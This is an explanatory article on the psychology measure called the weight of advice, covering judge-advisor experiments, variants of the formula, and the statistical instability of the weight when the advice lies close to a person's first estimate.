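# The weight of advice: measuring how far people move towards their peers when they revise a numerical estimate

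## The experiment: estimate, see what others said, estimate again

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards somebody else's estimate when revising their own. Psychologists compute it from experiments that all follow roughly the same steps: people estimate a quantity, see what one or more other people answered, and estimate it again. Someone who ignores the other answer has a weight of 0, someone who switches to it has a weight of 1, and someone who moves halfway has a weight of 0.5. The quantities have included historical dates, calorie counts, the ages of strangers in photographs and the number of stars in the Milky Way. Researchers want to know how much people use their peers' estimates, and whether they would do better to use them more.

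Many forecasters already work this way. In a Delphi survey, a standard method for panels of experts, members submit forecasts anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and forecast again. Members of a forecasting team do much the same when they look at each other's probabilities. *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) gives a baseball example in which someone puts the Mets' chance of making the playoffs at 75%, hears an advisor say 10%, and settles on 25%. That person has moved 50 of the 65 percentage points between the two opinions, a weight of about 0.77.

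If a team's members move that much, averaging their forecasts may help less. Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* cites an older study of inflation forecasts, which found that averaging several forecasters beat relying on any one of them. But averaging works because forecasters make different mistakes, and people who have seen each other's numbers may start to make the same ones. Anyone who plans to average a team's forecasts would therefore want to know how far the members have already moved towards each other.

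### One trial

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. In the paper's sample trial, the student's best estimate is 1905. Students also typed a low and a high estimate, chosen so that they were 95% sure the true year lay between the two.

The students learned that there would be a second round only after answering all fifteen questions. The Suez question then appeared again, followed by the student's own estimate of 1905, an estimate of 1830 from "advisor K", and a blank for a final answer.

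In this trial, the personal estimate, x1, is the date the student gave alone, 1905. The group figure, g, is the date the student then saw, 1830. It is called the group figure even when, as here, the "group" is one person. The distance, d, is the group figure minus the personal estimate, so 1830 − 1905 = −75 years. It is negative because the advisor's date is earlier. The second estimate, x2, is the date the student enters after seeing the group figure. If it is 1890, the student has moved 15 of the 75 years towards the advisor's date, and the weight of advice is 15/75 = 0.2.

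The canal opened in 1869. The student's estimate was 36 years too late and advisor K's was 39 years too early, so moving halfway towards K's estimate would have left the student less than two years off. The student had no way of knowing that the two errors would nearly cancel.

### The judge–advisor procedure

This kind of experiment is usually called a judge-advisor system, a name that comes from Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge makes the final decision, and the advisor only gives an opinion. According to Treffenstädt (2017), *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Sniezek and Buckley thought the field needed it because research on groups mostly studied equal partners who settle on an answer together, and research on individual judgment left other people out. Little of either applied to a manager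 who listens to a colleague and then decides alone.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then removed the feedback and offered advice. Even well-trained people took some advice from novices, apparently because they did not like to reject help completely. People also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and *Taking advice* attributes this to a wish to share responsibility. This was early evidence that people move towards an advisor for reasons other than thinking the advisor is right. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how people weighted advice in three studies and what they would pay for it in a fourth. Their main finding was that people give a peer's opinion less weight than their own, and their name for this, egocentric discounting, is still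 used.

The procedure has since become standard. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about four in five of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, participants answer a set of numerical questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers whether or not they want it, and then revise their answers. This takes minutes, and the stake is usually a small payment for accuracy.

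Most of these features have a purpose, and some have a cost.

Participants answer many questions (15 in Yaniv's first study, 42 in some later work) because researchers can learn little about a person from a single revision. On any one question, the advisor's number may happen to look silly, or the person may know the answer.

The bonus gives people a reason to take the peer's number seriously. Yaniv paid one shekel, about 30 cents, for each final estimate whose error was smaller than average. First estimates earned nothing, which could be a weakness in designs where participants revise each answer before moving on to the next question. They soon realise that they will get a second chance, and may put less thought into the first answer. Yaniv's students could not do this, because they finished all their first estimates before they heard of a second round.

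Yaniv gave the advisor on each question a different letter and never showed the correct answers, so the students could not work out which advisors to trust or whether their own guesses were any better. They also typed their answers in private and did not have to justify them to anyone. These conditions remove most of the social pressure people would feel in a meeting. They also make the experiment unlike most advice at work, where, as Kämmer and colleagues point out, the two people usually know each other and often expect to go on working together.

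The screen often shows people their own first estimate next to the peer's. This rules out forgetting as an explanation for a changed answer. It probably also makes it easy to type the same number again.

### What the group figure can be

One peer's answer is the simplest case. With several peers, the experimenter has to choose between showing all the answers and showing a summary.

Yaniv and Milyavsky showed lists of two, four or eight estimates. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) showed five estimates, listed underneath the participant's own. In their sample question, about the calories in an orange, the participant has answered 100 and the five peers have answered 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50.

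The group figure here depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean of the five estimates is about 137. The median, the middle value when they are put in order, is 90. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the five numbers together and taking the fifth root, is about 111. The participant's first estimate of 100 is above the median but below both means, so a revision to 95 moves towards the median and away from the means. When participants see a list, the researcher chooses g afterwards, and that choice can determine whether a revision counts as moving towards the group or away from it.

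Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, compared showing people all of their peers' estimates with showing them only the average. They asked 216 people, in groups of twelve, 42 questions on quantities such as the number of marbles in a jar and the population of Tokyo. After each personal estimate, the participant was given information about the answers of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 other group members. Some people saw the full list in ascending order, some saw it in random order, and some saw only the geometric mean and the number of estimates used to calculate it.

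Jayles and colleagues use the geometric mean because, they argue, people represent numbers logarithmically in their heads, so that the step from 1,000 to 10,000 feels about as large as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Guesses about large unknown quantities tend to spread out in the same way, so one enormous guess can pull the ordinary mean far above nearly all the others. With answers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the ordinary mean is 3,700 and the geometric mean is 1,000.

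People moved further towards their peers when they saw the average of the peers' estimates than when they saw the full list, and the gap grew with the number of estimates. So a weight from a study that displayed averages is not directly comparable with one from a study that displayed lists, even if the peers were equally good at estimating.

Participants can be wrong about where the number they were shown comes from. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) studied how people respond to median advice in *Pushing away from representative advice*. In one of their surveys, participants were told that the number was another survey taker's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate pool of people, according to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the work. A median is normally a better guide than a random individual's answer, so those participants had better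 advice than they had reason to think.

### Real peers and manufactured ones

In early judge–advisor experiments, the advisors took part at the same time as the judges. Treffenstädt describes them writing down their advice in one room while the judges formed their first opinions in another. Many later studies instead used answers from earlier participants or computer-generated numbers.

In the first of Yaniv's three studies, the computer drew the advisor's answer at random from 50 real ones. This is about as close as a laboratory experiment can come to having participants ask a fellow student, but the experimenter cannot control how far the advice is from the participant's first estimate.

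For the second study, Yaniv had 120 real answers to each question. The computer ranked them by their distance from the participant's own estimate and picked one that was near, intermediate or far. "Near" meant the 24th closest of the 120. The average distances were 24 years for near answers, 50 for intermediate and 94 for far, but they varied from question to question and from person to person. Someone with a wild first guess is far from nearly everybody, so even their "near" advice may be a long way off. This makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of not knowing much about the question.

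The third study solved that by making the advice up. The computer took the participant's own estimate and added or subtracted a constant. The constant was 15, 18 or 20 years for near advice, 40, 43 or 45 for intermediate, and 70, 72 or 75 for far. Using three constants at each distance disguised the method, and according to Yaniv no participant detected it. The experimenter could set the distance exactly, and could also make half of the advice point towards the truth and half away from it. But the advice no longer reflected anybody's knowledge, and it barely improved people's accuracy, whereas real advice had clearly improved it in the first two studies.

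Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, also based the advice on the true answer. In their first experiment, 35 students estimated the calories in 20 dishes. The computer then shifted each estimate towards the true value, by about 5% of that value for close advice and about 50% for distant advice, and added some random noise. If a student put a 600-calorie dish at 450, close advice would be around 480 and distant advice around 750, which is as far above the true value as the student's estimate was below it. The students believed that the advice came from 100 earlier participants. At the end, Hütter and Ache checked for suspicion and then told the students what had really happened.

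Manufactured advice seems clearly better than real peers' estimates for measuring how people respond to the distance between the advice and their own estimate. It is much less useful for finding out whether they are right to respond that way, since that depends on how accurate real peers are.

### Why people must answer first, and what asking them may change

Suppose a student sees advisor K's estimate of 1830 and answers 1850, without having been asked for an earlier estimate. The student may have started at 1905 and moved most of the way to 1830, or may have thought 1850 all along and ignored advisor K. Only the first estimate, x1, would let us distinguish these cases. A control group that sees no advice would show how far people move on average, but not how far any one person moved.

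Asking for x1 may change what a person does next, because someone who has typed 1905 has already committed to an answer. Himmelstein and Budescu treat this as a case of measurement reactivity, the general problem that a test given before a treatment can alter the treatment's effect.

The evidence on how much asking for a first estimate matters is mixed. Rader and colleagues ran five studies comparing people who formed their own judgment before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. The advice-first group gave fewer answers close to the advice, because they treated it as a starting point and adjusted away from it. But in the photograph task, according to the Association for Psychological Science, the advice-first group saw the number before they saw the face. The groups therefore differed in the order of information as well as in whether they were asked for a first estimate,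 so the result cannot be attributed to the first estimate alone.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel came closer to isolating the effect of stating an estimate first. In their first study, people estimated the calories in a food, saw five peers' answers and revised. Their final answers were off by 76.2 calories on average. In the second study, different people saw six peers' answers before giving any estimate of their own, and were off by 76.0. One possible explanation is that people who know what the food is form a private estimate even when nobody asks for one. But this compares accuracy across two separate samples, and two groups can be equally accurate while giving their peers' answers quite different weights.

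Himmelstein and Budescu tested whether asking people for a first estimate changes how much weight they give to advice. They showed people pictures of 40 recipes and asked them to estimate the calories. One group of 196 people gave a first estimate for every dish, and another group of 148 gave one for only some of the dishes. The researchers used the complete answers to model how a person's guesses about some dishes predict their guesses about others, then used the model to fill in the second group's missing first estimates. When people hadn't been asked for a first estimate, they gave the advice more weight and no longer clung to their starting point.

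The filled-in estimates are inexact guesses, so this method cannot detect when someone keeps an unspoken estimate exactly. The result also conflicts with that of Rader and colleagues, whose participants kept their estimates away from the advice when they saw it first. Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that people felt they knew more about the questions in those earlier tasks than they do about calories, which is plausible but an explanation after the fact. If they are right about calories, the usual procedure of asking for an estimate first makes people look more stubborn on that topic than they would otherwise be.

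## Computing the weight

Suppose a person's second estimate is a mix of their personal estimate, x1, and the group figure, g. If the group figure makes up a share w of the mix, then

x2 = (1 − w)·x1 + w·g

This is the same as x2 = x1 + w·(g − x1), and solving for w gives the weight of advice:

w = (x2 − x1) / (g − x1)

The weight, w, is the movement divided by the distance, as in the Suez Canal trial. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who estimates 150, sees 163 and settles on 155. That person has moved 5 of the 13 units, so w = 5/13, or about 0.38.

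The formula goes back to Harvey and Fischer's 1997 study and has several names. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, call the result an "advice taking" score. Physicists who study crowds call their version "sensitivity to social influence". Some researchers report 1 − w, the weight people keep on their own estimate, so a high number in one paper can mean the same as a low number in another.

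### The formula always fits

The weight can be computed whether or not the person combined g and x1, because exactly one value of w makes the equation true whenever the two differ. When they are equal, nobody can tell whether the person stuck or switched, and w is undefined. The person who went from 150 to 155 has a weight of 0.38 whether they averaged the two numbers, giving more weight to their own, or ignored the 163, thought about the question again and decided that 150 was a little low.

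The risk of misreading the weight grows with the time between the two estimates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate in view. Some would surely have changed their answers even without seeing the program's estimate, and the formula would count that drift as movement towards the program or away from it.

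The equation also treats the revised estimate as an average of the two numbers, even when the person picked one of them. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, pooled over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people often pick one.

If people average by a fixed rule, w also implies how precise they think the group figure is relative to their own estimate, where a more precise estimate has less random error. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) derives this ratio as w/(1 − w). A weight of 5/13 gives 5/8, so the person acts as if the group figure were about 60% as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 implies equal precision, and a weight of 1 implies that the group figure is infinitely more precise, which few people who copy a stranger's guess can believe. This interpretation requires the averaging rule to be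 true, and testing the rule takes more than a single trial. The regression in Rebholz (2023), for example, adds an error term and measures how well the same rule fits many trials.

### Weights below 0 and above 1

If the first estimate is 150 and the group figure is 163, a second estimate of 150 gives a weight of 0, 156.5 gives 0.5, and 163 gives 1. Someone who goes past the group figure to 170 has moved 20 units when the distance was 13, so the weight is 1.54. Someone who drops to 145 has moved 5 units away from the group, so the weight is −0.38.

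A negative weight can reflect distrust of the source or second thoughts that have nothing to do with it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret it as a sign of distrust, for instance because the person thinks the source is biased.

A weight above 1 can be sensible, although Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, see no reason why anyone should weight advice by more than 100% and suggest that it may be conceptually impossible. Suppose I guess 150, see that the group figure is 163, and know that people tend to guess too low on this kind of question. My guess was low even compared with those of people who tend to guess low, so it is sensible to move past 163 to 170. This revision uses the group figure, even though 170 is not an average of the two numbers.

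### What absolute values do to the direction

Many studies calculate the weight from the sizes of the two differences and ignore their signs:

w = |x2 − x1| / |g − x1|

Häusser and colleagues use this version and illustrate it with a flight distance. A participant estimates 400 km, sees 500 km and answers 450 km, for a weight of 0.5. If the participant answers 350 km instead, the signed formula gives −0.5, but the absolute formula still gives 0.5, so moving away from the advice scores the same as moving halfway towards it. Under the absolute formula, an answer of 300 km would score 1, the same as adopting the advice in full.

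This matters most when one group of participants is more erratic than another. Häusser and colleagues kept 46 students awake all night and compared them with 50 who had slept. The sleepless students adjusted by 43% on average and the rested ones by 34%. Tired people may lean more on advice, but if they also change their answers more haphazardly, the absolute formula counts some of that noise as advice taking. With the signed formula, moves away from the advice would cancel some of the moves towards it.

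*The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018) has a similar problem. Participants guessed the correlation in a scatter plot, saw other players' guesses and revised their own. The paper measures resistance to social influence as 1 minus the absolute weight. A player who starts at 0.5, sees an average of 0.7 and moves away to 0.4 gets a resistance of only 0.5, even though they have resisted about as firmly as anyone can.

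Rosbach and colleagues discuss another variant, which divides the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the gap between the second estimate and the group figure. This keeps every score between 0 and 1. When the second estimate lies between the first estimate and the group figure, the sum equals the distance between them, so the score equals the ordinary weight. When it lies outside that range, the scores are strange, as these results for a personal estimate of 150 and a group figure of 163 show.

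| Second estimate | Signed weight | Absolute weight | Bounded variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.69 | 7.69 | 0.47 |
| 145 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 155 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 163 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 170 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.74 |

The further a revised estimate is from the group figure, in either direction, the closer the bounded score gets to 0.5. The person who went from 150 to 50 therefore scores about the same as someone who moved halfway to the group figure.

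The choice of formula often makes little difference, because most second estimates lie between the first estimate and the advice. Schultze and colleagues report exceptions in under 5% of cases. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used the absolute formula but kept only the 97% of trials where the second estimate fell in between, and on those the two formulas agree exactly.

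The formula printed in a paper may not be the one used in its analysis. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* gives the absolute formula and then a rule for dropping weights below −1. An absolute value cannot be negative, so either the analysis used the signed formula or the lower cutoff excluded nothing.

The signed formula seems clearly better. It takes no extra computation, and anyone who wants the absolute version can get it by dropping the minus signs from the results.

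### Quantities that span orders of magnitude

Suppose someone guesses that a city has 100 bridges, sees a group figure of 1,000 and changes the answer to 300. On a linear scale, they have moved 200 out of 900, a weight of 0.22. But measured by ratios, they have moved about halfway, because they tripled their estimate and tripling it again would bring it to 900.

The logarithmic version captures this. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, define the sensitivity to social influence, S, by

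x2 = x1^(1 − S) · g^S

Taking logarithms and solving gives

S = log(x2 / x1) / log(g / x1)

For the bridges, S = log 3 / log 10, or 0.48, whichever base the logarithms use. The researchers also divide every estimate by the true answer so that they can plot questions about different quantities on one graph, but the true answer cancels out of S.

Logarithms suited these experiments, run in France and Japan, because people knew very little about the topics and their answers to a single question could span several orders of magnitude. The group figure was the geometric mean of the last one or three answers. Some of those answers came from "virtual experts", a program that always entered the true value.

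Both scales give 0 for keeping the original estimate and 1 for adopting the advice. They also give similar weights when the numbers are close together. For a first estimate of 150, advice of 163 and a final answer of 155, the plain weight is 0.38 and the log weight is 0.39. The weights differ more for compromises between distant numbers. If the person had started at 1,000, seen 100 and answered 300, the plain weight would be 0.78 and the log weight 0.52. For any compromise, the log weight is higher than the plain weight when people move up and lower when they move down.

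The choice of scale affects at least one published result. In their 2021 comparison of lists with averages, Jayles and colleagues found, using the log scale, that people followed the group more when its figure was above their own than when it was below. On the plain scale, upward compromises would get smaller weights and downward ones larger weights, so the difference would shrink and might even reverse. I don't think this makes the finding wrong, since people probably think about such quantities in multiples, but it applies to proportional changes rather than absolute ones.

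Differences in how studies compute the weight also make comparisons between them less exact than they appear. The median S in the French experiment was 0.34. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) says that judge–advisor studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. The numbers are close, but the first is a median on the log scale and the second is mostly a mean on the plain scale.

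Logarithms only make sense for positive quantities with a real zero, such as populations or distances. They are no use for calendar years, because calling 1830 "4% less" than 1905 has no useful meaning.

### When the group mean includes the person's own estimate

In a Delphi survey, the panel average shown to each member normally includes that member's own forecast. Most laboratory studies leave the participant's own answer out of the average, so the same revision gets a different weight in the two cases.

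Take a group of n people, counting the participant, and let p be the mean of the other n − 1 estimates. The mean of the whole group is

m = (x1 + (n − 1)·p) / n

and its distance from the participant's own estimate is

m − x1 = ((n − 1) / n) · (p − x1)

Including the person's own estimate in the mean shortens the distance between the two. The movement, x2 − x1, is unchanged, so dividing it by the shorter distance multiplies the weight by n/(n − 1).

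Suppose a participant answers 100 and three peers answer 120, 140 and 160. The peers' mean is 140 and the group's mean, which includes the participant, is 130. If the participant's second estimate is 120, the weight is 20/40 = 0.5 on the peers' mean and 20/30 = 0.67 on the group's mean. If the second estimate is 130, the weights are 0.75 and 1. In that case the participant has treated all four estimates equally, so a weight of 1 on the group's mean does not mean that they disregarded their own.

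The correction is large in small groups. Using the whole group's mean instead of the peers' mean doubles the weight in pairs, but raises it by only 9% in groups of twelve. If people always gave their peers' mean a weight of 0.4, their weight on the whole group's mean would be 0.8 in pairs, 0.53 in groups of four and 0.44 in groups of twelve. A researcher who forgot the correction might conclude that people listen less in bigger groups.

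The same factor works for the log version if the group figure is a geometric mean. It does not work for medians. If the peers answer 120, 121 and 160, their median is 121, and adding the participant's 100 lowers it to 120.5. This raises the weight by about 2%, compared with 33% under the rule for means.

### One weight for several peers

When people see a list of estimates, researchers usually calculate a single weight on the list's average. This can badly misdescribe how a person used the estimates.

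Suppose a participant answers 100 and sees 110, 120 and 250, which have a mean of 160. The participant dismisses 250 as implausible, averages the other two with their own estimate and answers 110. Two of the three peers got as much weight as the participant's own estimate, so two-thirds of the second estimate came from other people. But the computed weight is only 10/60, or 0.17, so the participant appears to have barely listened.

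People may well weight their peers unequally. According to Schultze and colleagues, Yaniv and Milyavsky's model comparisons suggested that participants ignored the estimates furthest from their own and averaged the rest. But Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) used regression to estimate a separate weight for each piece of advice and found no evidence that the weights differed. If people do weight their peers equally, using a single weight on the plain mean loses no information.

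Peer estimates on opposite sides of the participant's own cause a worse problem. If the participant's estimate is 100 and the peers' are 80 and 110, the peer mean is 95. A participant who finds the 110 more convincing and moves halfway towards it, to 105, gets a weight of −1. That weight implies the participant moved away from the group, even though they compromised with one of its members.

Full adoption is also almost absent from the data when participants see a list, because a weight of exactly 1 requires them to answer with the list's geometric mean, which is hard to work out mentally. In the 2021 experiments, only two answers had a weight of exactly 1 across all the conditions that showed three or more estimates. A participant who copied one peer's number would usually be classed as compromising. The researchers justify using a single weight by arguing that people who see several estimates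 tend to focus on the middle of them, which is a reasonable approximation. But an average also hides how much the peers agree. Estimates of 139, 140 and 141 have the same arithmetic mean as 20, 140 and 260, but most people would find the first list more persuasive.

The weight also depends on when the neighbours' guesses are recorded. Almaatouq and colleagues let players watch their neighbours' guesses change and update their own several times, but calculated the weight from the neighbours' initial guesses. A player who starts at 0.5, while the neighbours drift from 0.7 to 0.6, may finish at 0.6 by copying the neighbours' current guess. The formula gives that player a weight of only 0.5, because 0.6 is halfway between the player's first guess and the neighbours' initial 0.7.

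If the experimenter shows the estimates one after another, a weight can be calculated at each step. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* does this for people guessing ages, dividing the change from the previous estimate by the distance between that estimate and the newest advice. Someone who starts at 40, sees 50 and moves to 44 has a weight of 0.4. If they then see 60 and move to 50, the new weight is 6/16, or 0.38. Measured from the start against the average advice of 55, the same person has a weight of 0.67. They gave moderate weight to each piece of advice, but their two moves together covered two-thirds of the distance to the average.

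### Averaging over trials and people

Researchers usually calculate w for every trial, average each participant's weights, and then compare group averages. The experiments in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* use this method. Other studies, including those of Schultze and colleagues, put the individual weights into a multilevel model, which accounts for which trials came from which person.

A single weight is weak evidence about the person who produced it. In the sleep study, differences between people accounted for only about 14% of the variation in weights. The rest came from the question, the advisor and chance. But each student completed 30 trials, which gives a reliability of about 0.83 out of 1 by the standard formula for the reliability of an average. A participant's average can therefore be fairly stable even though their individual weights vary from trial to trial.

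Love and colleagues point out that some people may trust a recommendation less when it is far from their own estimate, because it makes them doubt its source, while others may trust it more, because it makes them doubt themselves. Averaging over both groups can hide these opposite responses, giving a weight that doesn't change with distance.

The ordinary average also counts every trial equally, however short the distance was. Suppose a participant moves 5 units when the group figure is 10 away, and 10 units when it is 100 away. The weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average, which describes the typical trial, is 0.3. Across both trials, though, the participant covered 15 of 110 units, or 0.14.

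## Why the weight becomes unstable when the group figure is close

Suppose someone estimates 100, sees a group figure and changes the answer to 105. The same change of 5 gives very different weights depending on the group figure. If the group figure was 150, the weight is 5/50, or 0.1, and the person moved only a tenth of the way towards it. If it was 102, the weight is 5/2, or 2.5, and the person seems to have gone far past it. If it was 100, the distance is zero and the weight is undefined.

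If the second estimate is 95 instead, the weight becomes −0.1 when the group figure is 150 and −2.5 when it is 102. A shift of 5 in either direction hardly matters in the first case, but in the second it determines whether the person appears to reject the group's advice strongly or follow it to excess.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Some of the movement between two estimates has nothing to do with the group figure. Call this part e, for error, and let w be the weight the person really gave their peers. Then

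x2 = x1 + w·d + e

Researchers cannot see w or e separately. The usual formula gives them

(x2 − x1) / d = w + e/d

The computed weight is therefore the real weight plus the noise divided by the distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the error in the weight has standard deviation σ/|d| and variance σ²/d². Halving the distance doubles the typical error and quadruples the variance.

The table shows how this affects the measured weight for a person whose real weight is always 0.3 and whose second estimates have a standard deviation of 5 units around the intended answer. The values in the last column hold if the noise is normally distributed.

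| Distance | Standard deviation of the computed weight | Range holding about 95% of computed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −4.7 to 5.3 |
| 1 | 5 | −9.7 to 10.3 |

Whether the distance between a person's first estimate and the group figure is short depends on the noise. A difference of ten is large when people guess ages but negligible when they guess the population of Tokyo. The same formula holds for weights computed on logarithms, where the distance is short if the ratio of the first estimate to the group figure is close to 1.

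If the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, the errors at any one distance cancel out on average, so short distances make the weight imprecise without biasing it. Noise that pushes answers more in one direction than the other can also bias the weight.

### Where the noise comes from

Rounding is probably the most common source of this instability. Schultze and colleagues knew from experience that most people estimate the distance between two cities in round numbers, such as tens of kilometres, so they also rounded their made-up advice to tens to avoid suspicion. Suppose someone first estimates 400 km and wants to move 30% of the way to the group figure, but answers in tens. If the group figure is 500, they want 430 and type 430, for a weight of 0.3. If it is 420, they want 406 and type 410, for a weight of 0.5. If it is 410, they want 403 and type 400, for a weight of 0.

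Collecting more answers does not remove this error, because everyone who starts at 400, sees 410 and wants to move 30% answers 400 again instead of 403, and so scores exactly 0. They appear to have decided to ignore peers who nearly agree with them, although some people may really decide to do that.

Typing errors are rarer but larger. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, five of 24,927 age estimates (4, 391, 412, 445 and 569) fell outside the range from 20 to 83, and the researchers deleted them as likely typos. Someone who starts at 40, sees 43 and types 391 would otherwise get a weight of 117. But someone who starts at 40, sees 42 and types 51 instead of 41 would pass a range check and get a weight of 5.5.

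A slip in the first estimate is harder to spot. Suppose someone means 1,200, types 120, sees a group figure of 1,300 and then answers 1,230. They moved 30% of the way from the number they had in mind, but the computed weight is 1,110/1,180, or 0.94, which suggests they almost completely adopted the group figure. This can happen at any distance, and such slips may not be very rare. Schultze and colleagues used a failsafe that replaced the advice when an odd first estimate, usually an input error, would have made it absurd. It was triggered in 5.8% of trials with city distances and 2.5% of trials with calories.

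Answering with a mouse adds another kind of noise. Love and colleagues asked people to judge the mix of two colours on a sliding scale, and 26% of the weights fell below 0 or above 1. They contrast this with 4.6% in an earlier study by Soll and Larrick, and note that participants in such studies usually type their numbers. They attribute this to "motor noise", which occurs when someone tries to click on their old answer or the recommendation and misses slightly. A miss of half a point changes the weight by 0.5 if the recommendation is one point away, but only by 0.06 if it is eight points away.

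Love and colleagues support this by comparing phases of the experiment. Weights above 1 made up 14.3% of the total when the recommendations were accurate, and so tended to be near the person's own answer, but only 6.9% when the recommendations were often far off. That difference fits the formula, but it could also arise because people gave the inaccurate recommendations less weight, about 0.32 on average compared with 0.57 and 0.46 in the other two phases. Someone who aims to move a third of the way to the recommendation is less likely to overshoot it than someone who aims for half, even if their answers vary equally around their targets.

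People can also change their estimates because they have second thoughts. In 20% of their trials, Love and colleagues showed no recommendation and just asked for a second answer, to check whether people improved merely by answering twice. Such trials also show e directly, since there is no recommendation to move towards.

Second thoughts can inflate the weight even when the group figure is far from the first estimate. Suppose the true answer is 130, a person first says 100, and the peers say 120. If the person revises to 110 but would have done so without seeing the peers' figure, the weight is 0.5 even though the peers had no influence. Good second thoughts tend to move an estimate towards the truth, and the figure from informed peers tends to lie in the same direction.

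Finally, e includes reactions to parts of the display that the group figure leaves out. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who guesses an age of 25 and then sees several other guesses, one after another, that average 26.5. The last is 31, and the person finishes at 27. The weight on the average is 2/1.5, or 1.33, though the person made no mistake. They probably responded to the 31, and the average happened to be close to their first guess.

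### When the distance is zero

If the group figure equals the personal estimate, the formula divides by zero. This happens regularly when people answer in whole or round numbers and see a single peer's answer. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, 2.33% of first answers matched the advice exactly. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, the share was 2.6% for ages and 1.0% for trustworthiness. An average of several peers' answers is less likely to match anyone's answer exactly.

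An experiment's design can also make the distance zero. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* included one piece of advice that equalled the participant's first estimate by design, so anyone who still held that estimate when the advice appeared got no score for that step. In the calorie experiment by Schultze and colleagues, the closest advice was 5% above or below the first estimate, rounded to the nearest ten, so someone who estimated peas at 80 calories and was due to see 84 would have seen 80.

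Researchers normally drop trials where the participant's first estimate matches the group figure. This removes only two or three percent of trials, but they aren't a random sample, because people who match their peers probably know more about the question than people who don't. The clearest case is *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, where the advice was the correct answer. The 16 trials dropped for this reason, 2% of the total, were the ones where the participant had been right the first time, so the remaining weights on those questions describe only people who were initially wrong.

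A researcher could also use the dropped trials to estimate the size of e. When d is zero, the equation for the second estimate reduces to x2 = x1 + e, so any movement is noise. The result would probably be too low, though, because someone who has just seen a peer give the same answer has less reason than usual to think again.

### Why more data do not settle the average

Distances close to zero distort the results more than a distance of exactly zero, because they still produce a weight. To see how much, suppose noise always moves the second estimate 5 units up or down at random, and the distance is equally likely to be any value between −50 and 50.

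The computed weight is off by more than 1 whenever the distance is less than 5 in either direction, which happens in 10% of trials. It is off by more than 10 when the distance is less than 0.5 (1% of trials), and by more than 100 when the distance is less than 0.05 (0.1% of trials).

The same reasoning works in general. The error is larger than some number t when |e/d| > t, which is the same as |d| < |e|/t. So the distance has to fall inside a narrow band around zero. As long as distances near zero are not rare, the chance of landing in the band is proportional to its width. Making t ten times as large makes the band ten times as narrow, so the chance is a tenth of what it was. If e does not depend on d, then for large t

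P(|e/d| > t) ≈ 2·f(0)·E|e| / t

Here f(0) is the probability density of the distances at zero, and E|e| is the average size of the noise. In the example these are 1/100 and 5, so the result is 0.1/t, which matches the percentages above.

A chance proportional to 1/t falls slowly as t grows. In the example, errors between 1 and 10 occur in 9% of trials, errors between 10 and 100 in 0.9%, and errors between 100 and 1,000 in 0.09%. Errors in each band are ten times rarer than in the one before but ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount (about 0.23) to the average size of the error. There are infinitely many bands, so the average size is infinite.

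Positive and negative errors don't cancel in a large sample, because the largest error grows as fast as the sample. Among 1,000 trials, the largest error is typically around 140, enough to shift the average weight by 0.14 on its own. Among 10,000 trials, it is typically around 1,400, which shifts the average by the same amount. In a large study of this kind, the average weight has an even chance of being off by more than 0.16 and a one in ten chance of being off by more than 1. Those odds would be the same in a study a hundred times as large.

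*A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves that if a variable has a continuous density that is positive at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls only as 1/x², which is why the chance of a value beyond t is about 1/t. *Mathematics of learning* notes that averages of such reciprocals approach a Cauchy distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The average of a million draws from it is as scattered as a single draw.

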